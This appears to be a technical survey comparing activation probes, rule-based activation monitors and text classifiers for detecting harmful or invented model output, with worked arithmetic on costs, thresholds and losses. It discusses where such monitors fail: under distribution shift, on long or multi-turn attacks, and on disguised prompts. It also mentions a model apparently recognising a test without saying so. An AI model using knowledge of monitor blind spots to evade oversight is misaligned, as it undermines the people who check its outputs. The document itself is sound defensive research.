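Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Let **w** = (1.2, −0.8, 0.6) and *b* = −2. At token 262 of the ankle answer, the year of the invented citation, let **h** = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). The weighted sum is 2.4 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 3.5. Adding *b* gives 1.5, so the score is σ(1.5) = 0.82, just above the threshold of 0.8. At an ordinary word in the advice, let **h** = (0.1, 0.9, −0.6). The weighted sum is −0.96, adding *b* gives −2.96, and the score is 0.05.

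A weighted sum can detect something as abstract as an invented source if the model represents "invented" as a single direction among its activations, because training can then point **w** along that direction. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) cites the common hypothesis that models represent many high-level concepts this way, but also growing evidence that some features have a more complicated shape.

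A high probe score means only that the activations resemble those of the harmful training examples, which can happen when a harmless text shares their topic. Rozenfeld and colleagues warn that a probe trained on hate speech will also flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures.

### Training token scores on exchange labels

Cunningham and colleagues' probe is trained on labels for whole exchanges but scores every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would treat the paragraph as harmful in one and harmless in the other, and push its score towards 0.5.

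They solved this by weighting each token's error by exp(*z*_t/τ), where *z*_t is the probe's sum before the sigmoid, smoothed over 16 tokens, and τ is a constant they set to 1. They then scaled the weights to add up to 1. If three positions in a harmful exchange have sums of −3, −2 and 2, their weights are 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%. The probe can give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score somewhere later. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting makes one confident false alarm dominate the error, which is what a builder wants if a single alarm will block the rest of the response.

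In tests on recorded attacks, the weighting and the smoothing each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it the most. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their training exchanges, because adding more didn't improve the probe.

### More layers and higher-order terms

A probe can read several layers if the builder joins their vectors into one long vector. The formula stays the same, but **w** gets longer. When Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, a probe on all layers missed about 1.4% of the recorded attacks, and probes on fewer layers missed more. Reading every layer also means the builder doesn't have to guess which one holds the signal.

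Oldfield and colleagues use activations from a single layer, averaged over the prompt. They start with a linear probe and add terms for pairs of activations, triples and so on. A pair term multiplies two activations, so it can respond to a combination that a weighted sum would miss. For example, if one activation rises with talk of explosives and another with step-by-step instructions, their product is large only when both are present.

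The probe's terms are trained one order at a time, with the earlier ones frozen, so the probe still works if it stops early. With a cut-off of 0.2, it computes the next term only if the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. In tests on four models, the extra terms improved accuracy over a linear probe by up to 10% for some models and types of harmful prompt. Stopping early did about as well as computing every term, and on average took little more computation than a linear probe.

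### Probes with adapters and retrained layers

The best probes of Obeso and colleagues used adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. An adapter keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For example, if the large matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin ones have 16 columns or rows, the adapter has 131,072 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. The builder trains the adapter and the probe together so that the activations become easier to classify.

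An adapter changes the model, so using the adapted model to generate responses may change the answers. If the original model generates them instead, the adapted model has to process all the text in a second run, and monitoring then takes much more compute.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a classifier that shares all the language model's computation up to the last layer, then runs its own retrained copy of that layer. This leaves the model that writes the response unchanged. They also tried retraining the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and found no clear gain over retraining only the last layer.

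Another of their designs keeps the linear probe but adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information. The probe reads only the activations at the question's last token, where the question may lead the model to gather the relevant evidence. But processing the extra tokens takes more compute than running the probe and adds a short delay.

### GAVEL: rules over activation features

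A probe trained on "phishing" outputs one number with no reason for it. GAVEL, a system by Rozenfeld and colleagues, instead detects 23 smaller features, which they call cognitive elements, and uses written rules to combine them. Some elements are things the model does, such as making a threat or telling someone to click, and others are topics, such as taxation.

For the detector's training data, GPT-4.1 wrote short example texts for each element, and 300 samples were used per element. The monitored model was then told to think about the element while revising each text, and its activations were recorded as it wrote. This produced clearer signals than having the model merely read the examples. The detector found 95.5% of the elements on average when it used the outputs of the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that brings in information from other tokens, compared with 82.3% when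 it used the outputs of each layer's other main part.

The detector is a small neural network that works through the response five tokens at a time and gives a probability for each of the 23 elements. Several can be high at once. When an element appears, the system marks it as present, in most of the tests for the whole conversation, and checks the rules again. The phishing rule is

create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information).

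Suppose a user asks a model to write an email from a bank. The monitor detects the element "create content" at token 10 but raises no alarm, because the rule also requires a second element. At token 85 the email tells its reader to click a link, which satisfies the rest of the rule and triggers the alarm. A reviewer can see both elements and the tokens that triggered them.

Writing the rule down also makes it easy to criticise, which is one reason to do so. For example, a newsletter that invites readers to click a link satisfies it, and so might a conversation in which the model writes a poem and, an hour later, explains where to enter a password.

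On 500 harmless conversations about related subjects, the phishing rule raised almost no false alarms, whereas a single activation classifier for phishing flagged 35%. The full set of rules did less well on more general material, flagging 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot dialogues, and 0.8% from DialogueSum, a collection of everyday conversations. An operator could hardly act on 8.8% of ordinary chats. GPT-4.1 wrote both the misuse conversations and the training examples, which may have made the misuse easier to detect.

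The features seem to capture more than English vocabulary. Trained only on English examples, GAVEL caught 86% to 98% of the misuse conversations in Spanish and Mandarin across four categories. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could get harmful output while keeping the relevant elements inactive.

### Translating activations into words

Probes and GAVEL detect only what they were trained to detect. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives another model's activations in place of some words in its prompt, followed by a question about them. The first model learns from questions with known answers, such as what text came before or after.

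Researchers can ask such questions only when they already know what the activations should contain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limitation by using two copies of the monitored model. The first describes an activation vector **h** in words, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between **h** and the rebuilt vector, which favors descriptions that preserve what was in the activation. The trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

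The descriptions can include invented details, such as a king whom a text about a historical dynasty never mentions. Their general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs at neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

The compute these tools need is another obstacle to using them on everything. If a description takes 100 tokens, a model as large as the one being monitored has to write 40,000 tokens to describe every token of the ankle answer. Something then has to read the descriptions and decide whether to raise an alarm.

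*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such tools can outperform a monitor that reads the transcript only when the activations contain information the transcript lacks, such as a secret the model learned in training. It also notes that tests of activation oracles use questions tailored to a known answer. An operator watching live traffic often doesn't know what to ask.

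The descriptions have already been useful in audits, where people have time to check them. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to find cases where the model seemed to recognise a test without saying so. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitors that read activations are becoming more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That would leave less for a text monitor to find.

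### What a score costs per token

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much computation a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, needs. They count 46 layers in the model and 4,096 activations per layer, so **w** has 46 × 4,096 = 188,416 weights. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

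| Computation | Operations per token | Share of the 27B model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 8,192 | 0.000015% |
| Linear probe, 46 layers | 377,000 | 0.0007% |
| Text classifier, 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 15% |
| The monitored model, 27 billion parameters | 54 billion | 100% |

The text classifier needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the larger probe. If the model had twice as many activations, the ratio would still be over 10,000.

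Operation counts leave out the work of collecting the activations and passing them to the probe. Rozenfeld and colleagues timed the whole process for GAVEL, whose detector is larger than a linear probe. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds each token already took, or about 0.7%. This overhead is small, though far more than one would estimate from the table for a linear probe.

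A probe's score is also ready almost as soon as the token is, while a separate classifier can start running only after the token has been generated.

### Access and changes of policy

A company that uses a model through another company's interface normally receives only text, perhaps with some token probabilities. It can add any of the text monitors but can't train a probe on that model. It could run an open model over the same text and probe that instead, as Obeso et al. and Gupta and Buscaldi did in their cross-model tests. But an open model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, twice as many as the 4-billion-parameter classifier, so the probe would no longer take less computation than the classifier.

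Even an operator with full access normally has to train a separate probe for each model, because two models' activation vectors can differ in length and the same position means different things in each. Updating a model can also shift its activations, so the operator has to recheck the probe afterwards. A text monitor can stay in place when the monitored model changes, although the new model may write differently. GAVEL's example texts and rules carry over to a new model, but the builder has to record new activations and retrain the detector.

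Prompted text monitors are also easier to update when a policy changes. Suppose an operator that used to block all advice on picking locks decides to allow it for people locked out of their own homes. With a prompted model, the operator can add a sentence to the instructions and test the result the same day. With a probe or a word-count monitor, it has to relabel the affected examples and train again. Training is quick for either, so most of the delay comes from the labelling. GAVEL needs only a new rule if its elements already cover the distinction, but none of its 23 elements concerns who owns the home.

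## Accuracy of text and activation monitors in matched tests

A language model computes its activations from the text it reads. As long as its weights don't change, the same text gives the same activations, which limits what a probe can add to a text monitor. Gao states the limit precisely. Let *O* be everything a text monitor can read at the moment of judgement, *A* = *f*(*O*) the activations the model computes from it, and *Y* the thing to predict, such as whether a prompt is harmful. Then

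I(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0.

The left side is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much *A* would still reveal about *Y* to someone who already knows *O*. Any rule *h*(*A*) that a probe applies to the activations is also a rule about the text, *h*(*f*(*O*)). A text monitor that could compute any function could therefore do at least as well as the best probe.

Real text monitors have limited data and compute. To copy a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model exactly, a text monitor would have to run that model, at 54 billion operations per token. A smaller monitor has to learn separately what the larger model has already learned. For example, a model trained on much of the literature on sprains may represent the invented citation in the ankle answer as unfamiliar. A probe then only has to learn which direction in the activations stands for "unfamiliar", while a word-count monitor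 would need information about which papers exist.

The limit also assumes that the text monitor receives everything the model received. If an operator gives the text monitor only the last message of a long conversation, the activations can still carry information from earlier messages.

A probe that wins a test has therefore beaten one text monitor that had a particular amount of training. Gao points out that such a win doesn't show that activations hold privileged information.

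### Probes against language models

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared how well probes and language models of several sizes recognise prompts where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B, using prompts written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets, most of them natural text. GPT-4o also labelled the test prompts, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones, which made the task easier for every monitor.

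Some of the competing language models were given only instructions, and others had extra training on the same GPT-4o prompts. The best probes had a higher average AUROC than the one-billion-parameter models, both versions of Gemma 3 12B, and Llama-3.1-8B with only instructions. They had a lower average AUROC than Llama-3.1-8B with extra training, and than Gemma 3 27B and Llama-3.3-70B with only instructions.

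The probes did worse when false alarms had to be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes prompts and the best language model caught 55%. Even the prompted Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lower AUROC, caught more than the probes at this rate. The probes needed about a million times less computation.

Kramár and colleagues compared how well probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and three prompted Gemini models detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the prompt alone. They combined the error rates on nine test sets into one weighted figure. A false alarm on an unrelated prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity.

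By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%, the best probe 2.38% and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 3.71%. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their results table Flash and Pro have lower errors than every probe. The margins of error are wide, so it is safest to treat the best probes and the two larger models as about equally accurate. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

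Results differ greatly between test sets, which the overall figures don't show. The table compares prompted Flash with the probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further work, and with a simple linear probe that averages over the whole prompt.

| Test prompts | Flash, prompted | Chosen probe | Averaging linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
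| Very long harmless prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions, wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Harmless cybersecurity conversations, wrongly flagged | 19.7% | 11.5% | 8.2% |
| Short attacks, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks built up over several turns, missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts, missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |

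The chosen probe raised about half as many false alarms as Flash on harmless cybersecurity questions, but missed about twice as many attacks that built up over several turns. Part of this difference may come from the thresholds, because Kramár and colleagues could tune each probe's threshold to the weights they had chosen, whereas the prompted models only answered yes or no. The two test sets missing from the table contain disguised attacks. Both kinds of monitor are less accurate when people try to evade them.

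Cunningham and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison. They trained a probe and two text classifiers on data from the same source, and set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public chatbot dataset. They then tested all three on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these testers had contributed to the training data.

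The probe, which used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, missed fewer attacks than the smaller text classifier and almost matched the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Although the monitors had equal false-positive rates on everyday conversations, the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the text classifiers did. An operator with many biologists among its users might therefore get more false alarms from the probe than its rate on everyday conversations suggests.

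Oldfield and colleagues tested probes and language models on labeling prompts from WildGuardMix, a benchmark with many prompts written to get past safeguards. Probes on activations from Gemma 3 27B scored higher than every language model tested. The linear probe had an F1 of 86.9 and the probe with higher-order terms had 88.5, compared with 86.6 for GPT-4o-mini, 83.2 for Claude 3 Haiku, 82.0 for o3-mini and 76.9 for the guard model Llama Guard 3.

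However, the probes were trained on about 69,000 examples labelled under the benchmark's own rules. The general models had one short instruction, which Oldfield and colleagues hadn't tuned much, and Llama Guard 3 had been trained on different rules. The linear probe's lead of 0.2 points over GPT-4o-mini is very small given these advantages. All three general models are also old now, and an operator choosing a text monitor today could test much stronger ones.

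### Probes against simple text classifiers

Comparing a probe with a large language model doesn't show whether the probe detects more than vocabulary. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested whether probes do so, using 15 open models and 38 activation readers that differed in their formula, their training data and the token they read. They trained two kinds of simple text classifier on the same prompts. One classifier counted words and gave rare words more weight (TF-IDF). The others scored sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that a small language model produces from whole prompts.

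Every monitor was nearly perfect on new prompts from the same sources as the training data. Mishra and colleagues therefore based their comparisons on 2,248 prompts with misleading wording. The harmful prompts used slang, technical terms or a respectable-sounding justification. The harmless ones contained violent words or had the elaborate framing of a jailbreak.

One of the activation readers was Latent Guard, a monitor that other researchers had published in 2025. It compares a prompt's activations **h** in each layer with two averages from training, **μ**⁺ for harmful prompts and **μ**⁻ for harmless ones. The score is the average over all layers of

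cos(**h**, **μ**⁺) − cos(**h**, **μ**⁻),

where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If the cosines in one layer are 0.62 and 0.58, that layer contributes 0.04 towards "harmful".

The published version of Latent Guard, which reads the last token of the prompt, had a median AUROC of 0.62. The word-count classifier reached 0.75 and had a higher AUROC than Latent Guard in all 15 models. The classifier had 4,000 training prompts and Latent Guard had 200, but training Latent Guard on the same 4,000 raised its AUROC only to 0.65.

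Mishra and colleagues also set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, about one in twenty. The table shows the median results for monitors trained on the 4,000 prompts, with Llama Guard 3 and the models' refusals for comparison.

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 32% |
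| Small neural network on activations | 0.81 | 36% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.75 | 24% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 33% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 0.81 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3, without extra training | 0.81 | 40% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32% |

The trained probes beat classifiers on word counts but only tied with those on sentence embeddings. Using activations didn't reduce the number of labels needed either. With 1,000 training prompts, the best activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.77 and the linear classifier on sentence embeddings had 0.80. McKenzie and colleagues had found that probes learn from fewer examples than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, but fine-tuning that model adjusts billions of parameters, while a classifier on sentence embeddings has about as few as a probe.

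The linear probe had a clear advantage only on harmful prompts with a persuasive justification. Its AUROC on these prompts was 0.11 higher than that of the linear classifier on embeddings, and it was ahead in all 15 models. The activations held useful information that the embeddings had apparently lost.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that check whether text complies with a written rule. They built a simple activation monitor from the difference between average activations for compliant and non-compliant text. They trained it on ten of eleven datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each dataset was held out once. Its mean AUROC was 0.728, the same as that of a word-count classifier.

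This average combines large differences in both directions. On a dataset of regulatory cases, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.78 and word counts had 0.52. On legal questions, the activation monitor had 0.55 and word counts had 0.87. The tie therefore doesn't mean the two signals are interchangeable on an operator's own data.

Sadhu and colleagues also checked whether monitors use the rule they are meant to enforce. Suppose a company must delete personal data within 90 days and has kept it for 400 days. A monitor should flag this, but not if the rule is changed to allow longer storage. Deleting, shuffling or replacing the rule left accuracy unchanged for every probe and guard model they tested. Some guard models never receive the operator's rule and so couldn't have used it, but one that did receive it cited the right clause more than 90% of the time and barely changed its verdict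 when a permissive clause replaced the original. Only step-by-step reasoning avoided the problem, so an operator whose rules change often has a reason to pay for a language model that reasons before it answers.

A word-count classifier without access to the rules could largely solve four of the seven public compliance benchmarks that Sadhu and colleagues examined. On these four, the activation monitor did no better than the strongest such classifier. High scores on them are therefore weak evidence that a monitor can apply a rule.

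Gao compared probes with text monitors on four tasks. On high-stakes prompts from McKenzie and colleagues, a text monitor based on words had an AUROC of 0.940 and a probe had 0.945. With thresholds intended to give a 5% false-positive rate, the probe caught 50% of the high-stakes prompts and the text monitor caught 38%. The actual false-positive rates were 1.0% for the probe and 0.3% for the text monitor, so some of the probe's advantage came from a more lenient threshold.

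For the other three tasks, Gao used a stronger text monitor that combined word features with predictions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two of these tasks involved agents, which are models that use tools. The probe's AUROC was 0.80 against the text monitor's 0.79 for predicting whether an agent would obey instructions planted by an attacker, and 0.87 against 0.85 for predicting failures in browser tasks. Adding the activations to the text monitor produced no gain distinguishable from chance on either task. The probe had its largest lead in AUROC on the third task, predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request. It scored 0.94 against the text monitor's 0.91 on requests absent from the training data.

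### When a probe tracks the model's refusal

Refusals are a special case because the model may represent its decision before it writes anything. Chat models receive a few fixed marker tokens between the end of the prompt and the start of the reply. Mishra and colleagues moved Latent Guard from the last token of the prompt to the last of these markers, using the same 200 training prompts. In this position, it detected a median of 44% of the harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false-positive rate. The median improvement for individual models was 7.4 percentage points, smaller than the 12-point gap between those two medians.

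To find out what the new score measured, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts on which two models disagreed, with one refusing and the other answering. Let π_A be the AUROC with which the monitor on model A predicts A's refusals on these prompts, and π_B the same for model B. Their statistic is

Π = π_A + π_B − 1.

Suppose both monitors measure only how harmful a prompt is and give identical scores. B answers every prompt that A refuses, so if π_A is 0.7, π_B must be 0.3, and Π is 0. If each monitor instead follows its own model's decision, both values can be high. For example, if π_A is 0.75 and π_B is 0.70, Π is 0.45.

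On one test set, the monitor's Π was 0.04 at the end of the prompt and 0.23 just before the reply. On the reworded prompts, Π just before the reply rose to 0.42. The model's probability of starting with a refusal had a Π of 0.49 on those prompts, so the monitor's score behaved much like a prediction of whether the model would refuse.

The effect of adding training data supports this interpretation. A linear probe at the same position caught 8.2 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did when trained on 200 prompts labelled by harm, but 2.5 points fewer when trained on 4,000. If the probe had been detecting harm, more harm labels should have improved it. Instead, they seem to have made it rely less on the refusal decision that had made it useful.

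Some of the original gain also came from how refusals were counted. Mishra and colleagues identified them by searching each reply for stock phrases, so refusals worded differently counted as answers. A check of 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals without a stock phrase. The monitor also flagged some full answers, so its gain wasn't entirely an artefact.

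A score that tracks a model's refusal decision can predict with little compute whether the model will refuse, but it is a poor independent check on whether that decision was right. When someone asked Gemma 3 12B how fraudsters fabricate invoices, supposedly to help prevent fraud, the model explained the techniques, and neither version of Latent Guard flagged the request. Mishra and colleagues also tested a commercial model that checks each prompt against a written definition of harm. It outperformed both the activation monitors and the models' own refusals, but it requires an extra call to an outside service for every prompt.

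The comparison between probes and text monitors depends on whether they judge the prompt or the response. Before the model replies, only its activations directly reveal a planned refusal. Once it has replied, any text monitor can see the refusal in the response, so any lead a probe gets from this information should shrink.

Guard models can also perform differently on the same text depending on whether they receive it as a user's prompt or a model's response. Sadhu and colleagues tested four guard models on each compliance case both ways, and all four did better when the case was presented as a response. WildGuard's AUROC, for example, rose from 0.785 to 0.875. An earlier draft of their paper had presented the cases as prompts to three of the guard models, which made the activation monitor's lead look larger than it was.

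### Changes between training and use

Probes can fail badly under distribution shift, when the data they are used on differs from their training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for harmful prompts were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, so in the worst cases they got almost every example wrong.

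A monitor's accuracy depends on both its threshold and how well it ranks prompts. If a new dataset lowers every score, a probe can miss all the harmful prompts even though they still score higher than the harmless ones. A new threshold would fix that failure, but not one where the probe ranks prompts poorly. AUROC ignores the threshold, so it drops only when the ranking gets worse.

In tests by Mishra and colleagues, activation monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on data like the training data, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for sentence embeddings and 0.96 to 0.98 for word counts. On the reworded prompts, the linear probe fell to 0.81, the embedding classifiers to 0.79 and 0.81, and word counts to 0.75. Llama Guard 3 fell from 1.00 to 0.81. All of them lost about 0.2, so this shift doesn't suggest that activation monitors are unusually fragile or unusually robust.

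Both kinds of monitor also did far worse on attacks inside very long prompts than on short attacks. The averaging linear probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, compared with 14% of short attacks. The prompted Flash Lite missed 55% and 11%, respectively.

Datasets sometimes differ in what they label "harmful" as well as in their text. When Oldfield and colleagues applied their linear probe to two other datasets, it still caught 79% and 85% of the harmful examples, but wrongly flagged 13% and 33% of the harmless ones. One prompt labeled harmless in the new data was a request for a love story in which the girl dies. The higher-order probe reduced the false-positive rate to 8% on the first dataset, but only to 32% on the second.

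A text classifier trained on the same labels would probably make many of the same mistakes. Prompted models therefore have the advantage under this kind of shift, because an operator can rewrite the policy in their prompt.

In experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended use improved the probes. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted model, Llama-3.3-70B. The prompted model was given none of these examples, so the comparison doesn't show which signal is better. It suggests, though, that an operator with a disappointing probe should label some of its own traffic before switching to a much more expensive monitor.

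### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

The choice of harmless examples can determine which monitor scores higher, because a monitor that only detects topic does well whenever the harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic. Mishra and colleagues cite Schwarz (2026), in which the AUROC of activation probes fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts about the same topic.

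Mishra and colleagues' results show how much can depend on this choice. In one comparison, they set the threshold using only harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a request for synonyms for "murder" in an essay. A linear probe that read the end of the prompt caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the models' refusals did. Llama Guard 3 and a neural network on sentence embeddings improved on the refusals by only about 3 points each.

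At the same threshold, however, the probe flagged 59% of the harmless prompts framed like jailbreaks, while the models refused only 4% of them. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold on those prompts instead, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught was 8 percentage points lower than the share the models refused. The probe had learned from many examples in its training data to allow harmless prompts with alarming words. The embedding classifiers didn't learn this from the same examples, so the activations did offer an advantage, but only on harmless prompts of that kind.

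Differences in training examples may also explain why Cunningham and colleagues' probe raised more false alarms than text classifiers on science requests, while Kramár and colleagues' probe raised fewer than Flash on cybersecurity questions. Kramár and colleagues' training set included harmless questions, selected and labelled by security experts, that closely resembled attacks. An operator comparing monitors should test them on the harmless requests that its own users are likely to make about the dangerous topic, and report false alarms on these requests separately from those on ordinary traffic.

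### Output confidence in short and long answers

A third signal, the model's confidence in its own words, can detect wrong answers better than a probe. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each answer and adjusting for length, and compared it with linear probes trained on the activations at the start of the answer.

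Confidence had a higher AUROC than the probe in five of the seven models. Roy and colleagues write that it scored higher in six, but their results table shows the probe ahead in the two smallest models, by 0.03 and 0.01. Confidence had its largest lead in Pythia-6.9B, where it scored 0.76 and the probe 0.66. In Qwen2.5-7B, the newest model, confidence scored 0.75 and the probe 0.67. The paper's introduction gives larger gaps for both of these models than the table does, so the exact margins are uncertain, but confidence is ahead in both places.

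Confidence was measured over the whole answer, while each probe used the activations at only one of five positions, starting just before the first answer token. The probes also had only about 400 training questions at a time. But a probe can give a score before the model has written anything, when confidence in the answer can't yet be measured. At that point the probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.63, which is better than guessing but too weak to be the only basis for blocking answers.

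Obeso and colleagues also found that token entropy performed slightly better than a linear probe on trivia, but their probes performed much better than semantic entropy on long answers.

Averaging a model's uncertainty over a long answer can hide an invention. Suppose the 370 sound tokens of the ankle answer have a mean entropy of 0.5 and the 30 tokens of the invented citation have a mean of 1.3. The average for the whole answer is then

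(370 × 0.5 + 30 × 1.3) / 400 = 0.56.

An answer with nothing made up might easily score 0.56 because its topic allows more varied wording. Scoring each token separately would make the citation stand out, but it would also flag every place where the model had several good words to choose from. A probe trained on labelled spans can learn to distinguish these cases. For short factual answers, confidence is the sensible method to try first because it needs no labels or training, and a probe justifies the expense of both only if it performs better.

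## Turning token scores into one verdict

A probe that scores every token produces 1,000 scores for a 1,000-token response, and the operator has to turn them into one decision about whether to raise an alarm. Training poses the reverse problem, because annotators often give a whole response one label, which the builder has to turn into a target for each token's score.

### Why harmless openings drift towards 0.5

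Suppose a model answers the same question about cleaning products twice, and both responses begin with the same 40 harmless tokens. Response A then explains how to make a toxic gas, while response B explains how to store the bottles. Annotators label A harmful (1) and B harmless (0). The model computes the same activations for both openings, so a probe must give each of those 40 tokens the same score in both responses.

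Ordinary training copies the response's label to every token and measures the error by cross-entropy. A token with probability *p* costs −ln *p* if its label is 1 and −ln(1 − *p*) if its label is 0. Each opening token appears once with each label, so its total cost is

−ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*).

This is 3.05 at *p* = 0.05 and falls to its minimum of 1.39 at *p* = 0.5, so training pushes the score of a shared opening to 0.5. If three in ten of the training responses with that opening turn harmful, training pushes the score to 0.3.

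A score of 0.5 is a correct forecast for these two responses. Kavumba and colleagues deliberately train for such a forecast, but a monitor meant to detect existing harm should score the opening near 0. If harmful responses are much rarer in use than in the training data, 0.5 would be far too high even as a forecast.

### Weighting the loss by the scores

The weighted loss that Cunningham and colleagues use avoids this. For a response with label *y* it is

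*L* = Σ_t *w*_t · BCE(*y*, σ(*z*_t)), with *w*_t = exp(*z*_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(*z*_s/τ).

BCE is the cross-entropy from above, and *z*_t is the smoothed sum before the sigmoid. A token with a high score reduces the weight of every other token in its response.

To see what happens to the opening, let each of its tokens have weight *w*_A in response A and *w*_B in response B. The cross-entropy of a token changes with *z* at the rate *p* − *y*. For fixed weights, the upward push from A and the downward push from B therefore cancel when *w*_A(1 − *p*) = *w*_B *p*, or

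*p* = *w*_A / (*w*_A + *w*_B).

Ordinary training gives both the same weight, which again gives 0.5. Now suppose each response has 100 tokens, and the probe has begun to detect the gas recipe. Ten tokens of A score +5, and all other tokens in both responses score −3. With τ = 1, an opening token has a weight of 0.000033 in A and 0.01 in B. The two pushes cancel at *p* = 0.003, so the harmful label now has almost no effect on the opening.

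The weights don't help at the start of training, when all scores are about equal. But the recipe appears only in responses labeled 1, so its scores rise and weight shifts to it from the opening. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights depend on the scores. With a very small τ only the highest-scoring token counts, and with a very large τ all tokens count equally, as in ordinary training.

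The weight has to depend on the score itself, not its distance from zero. Otherwise a confident and correct score of −3 in the opening of response A would get a large weight, and training would penalize the probe for it.

In a harmless response, the same formula makes stray high scores expensive. If one token of response B scores +5 and the other 99 score −3, the average cross-entropy over the tokens is only 0.10. The weighted loss is 4.85, because 97% of the weight falls on the stray token. (Both figures leave out the averaging over 16 tokens, which would shrink the spike before the loss is computed.)

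Anthropic had earlier proposed a loss that more closely matches how the monitor is used. At each token, it takes the highest probability so far as the prediction for the whole response, because a single alarm blocks everything that follows. However, the probe then learns only from the highest-scoring token, which early in training may be an uninformative one such as a comma. Another version starts with the ordinary loss and gradually shifts to the running maximum. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes trained with the score-weighted loss missed fewer attacks than those trained with either of these.

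### Finding the telling token in a span

Labels on short spans cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If only the last digits of "born in 2002" are wrong, a span label still marks "born" and "in" as invented, even though those words also appear in thousands of correct dates.

Obeso and colleagues therefore add a term that looks only at the highest score in each span:

*L* = (1 − ω) Σ_i *c*_i · BCE(*y*_i, *p*_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(*y*_s, max_(i in s) *p*_i).

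The left-hand sum covers single tokens, with *c*_i giving tokens inside entities ten times the weight of others. The right-hand sum covers spans. Suppose the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" have hallucination probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the date is invented. Before the tenfold weight is applied, the token losses add up to 6.3, nearly all of it from the first three tokens, which are not themselves wrong. The span loss is only 0.1, because it uses only the highest probability in the span. If the date is correct, the same scores produce a span loss of 2.3, and training lowers the probability for "02".

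During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. Early on, the token losses correct the probe's score on every token, which keeps the probe from settling on an arbitrary token. Later, the span losses concentrate the score where the evidence is.

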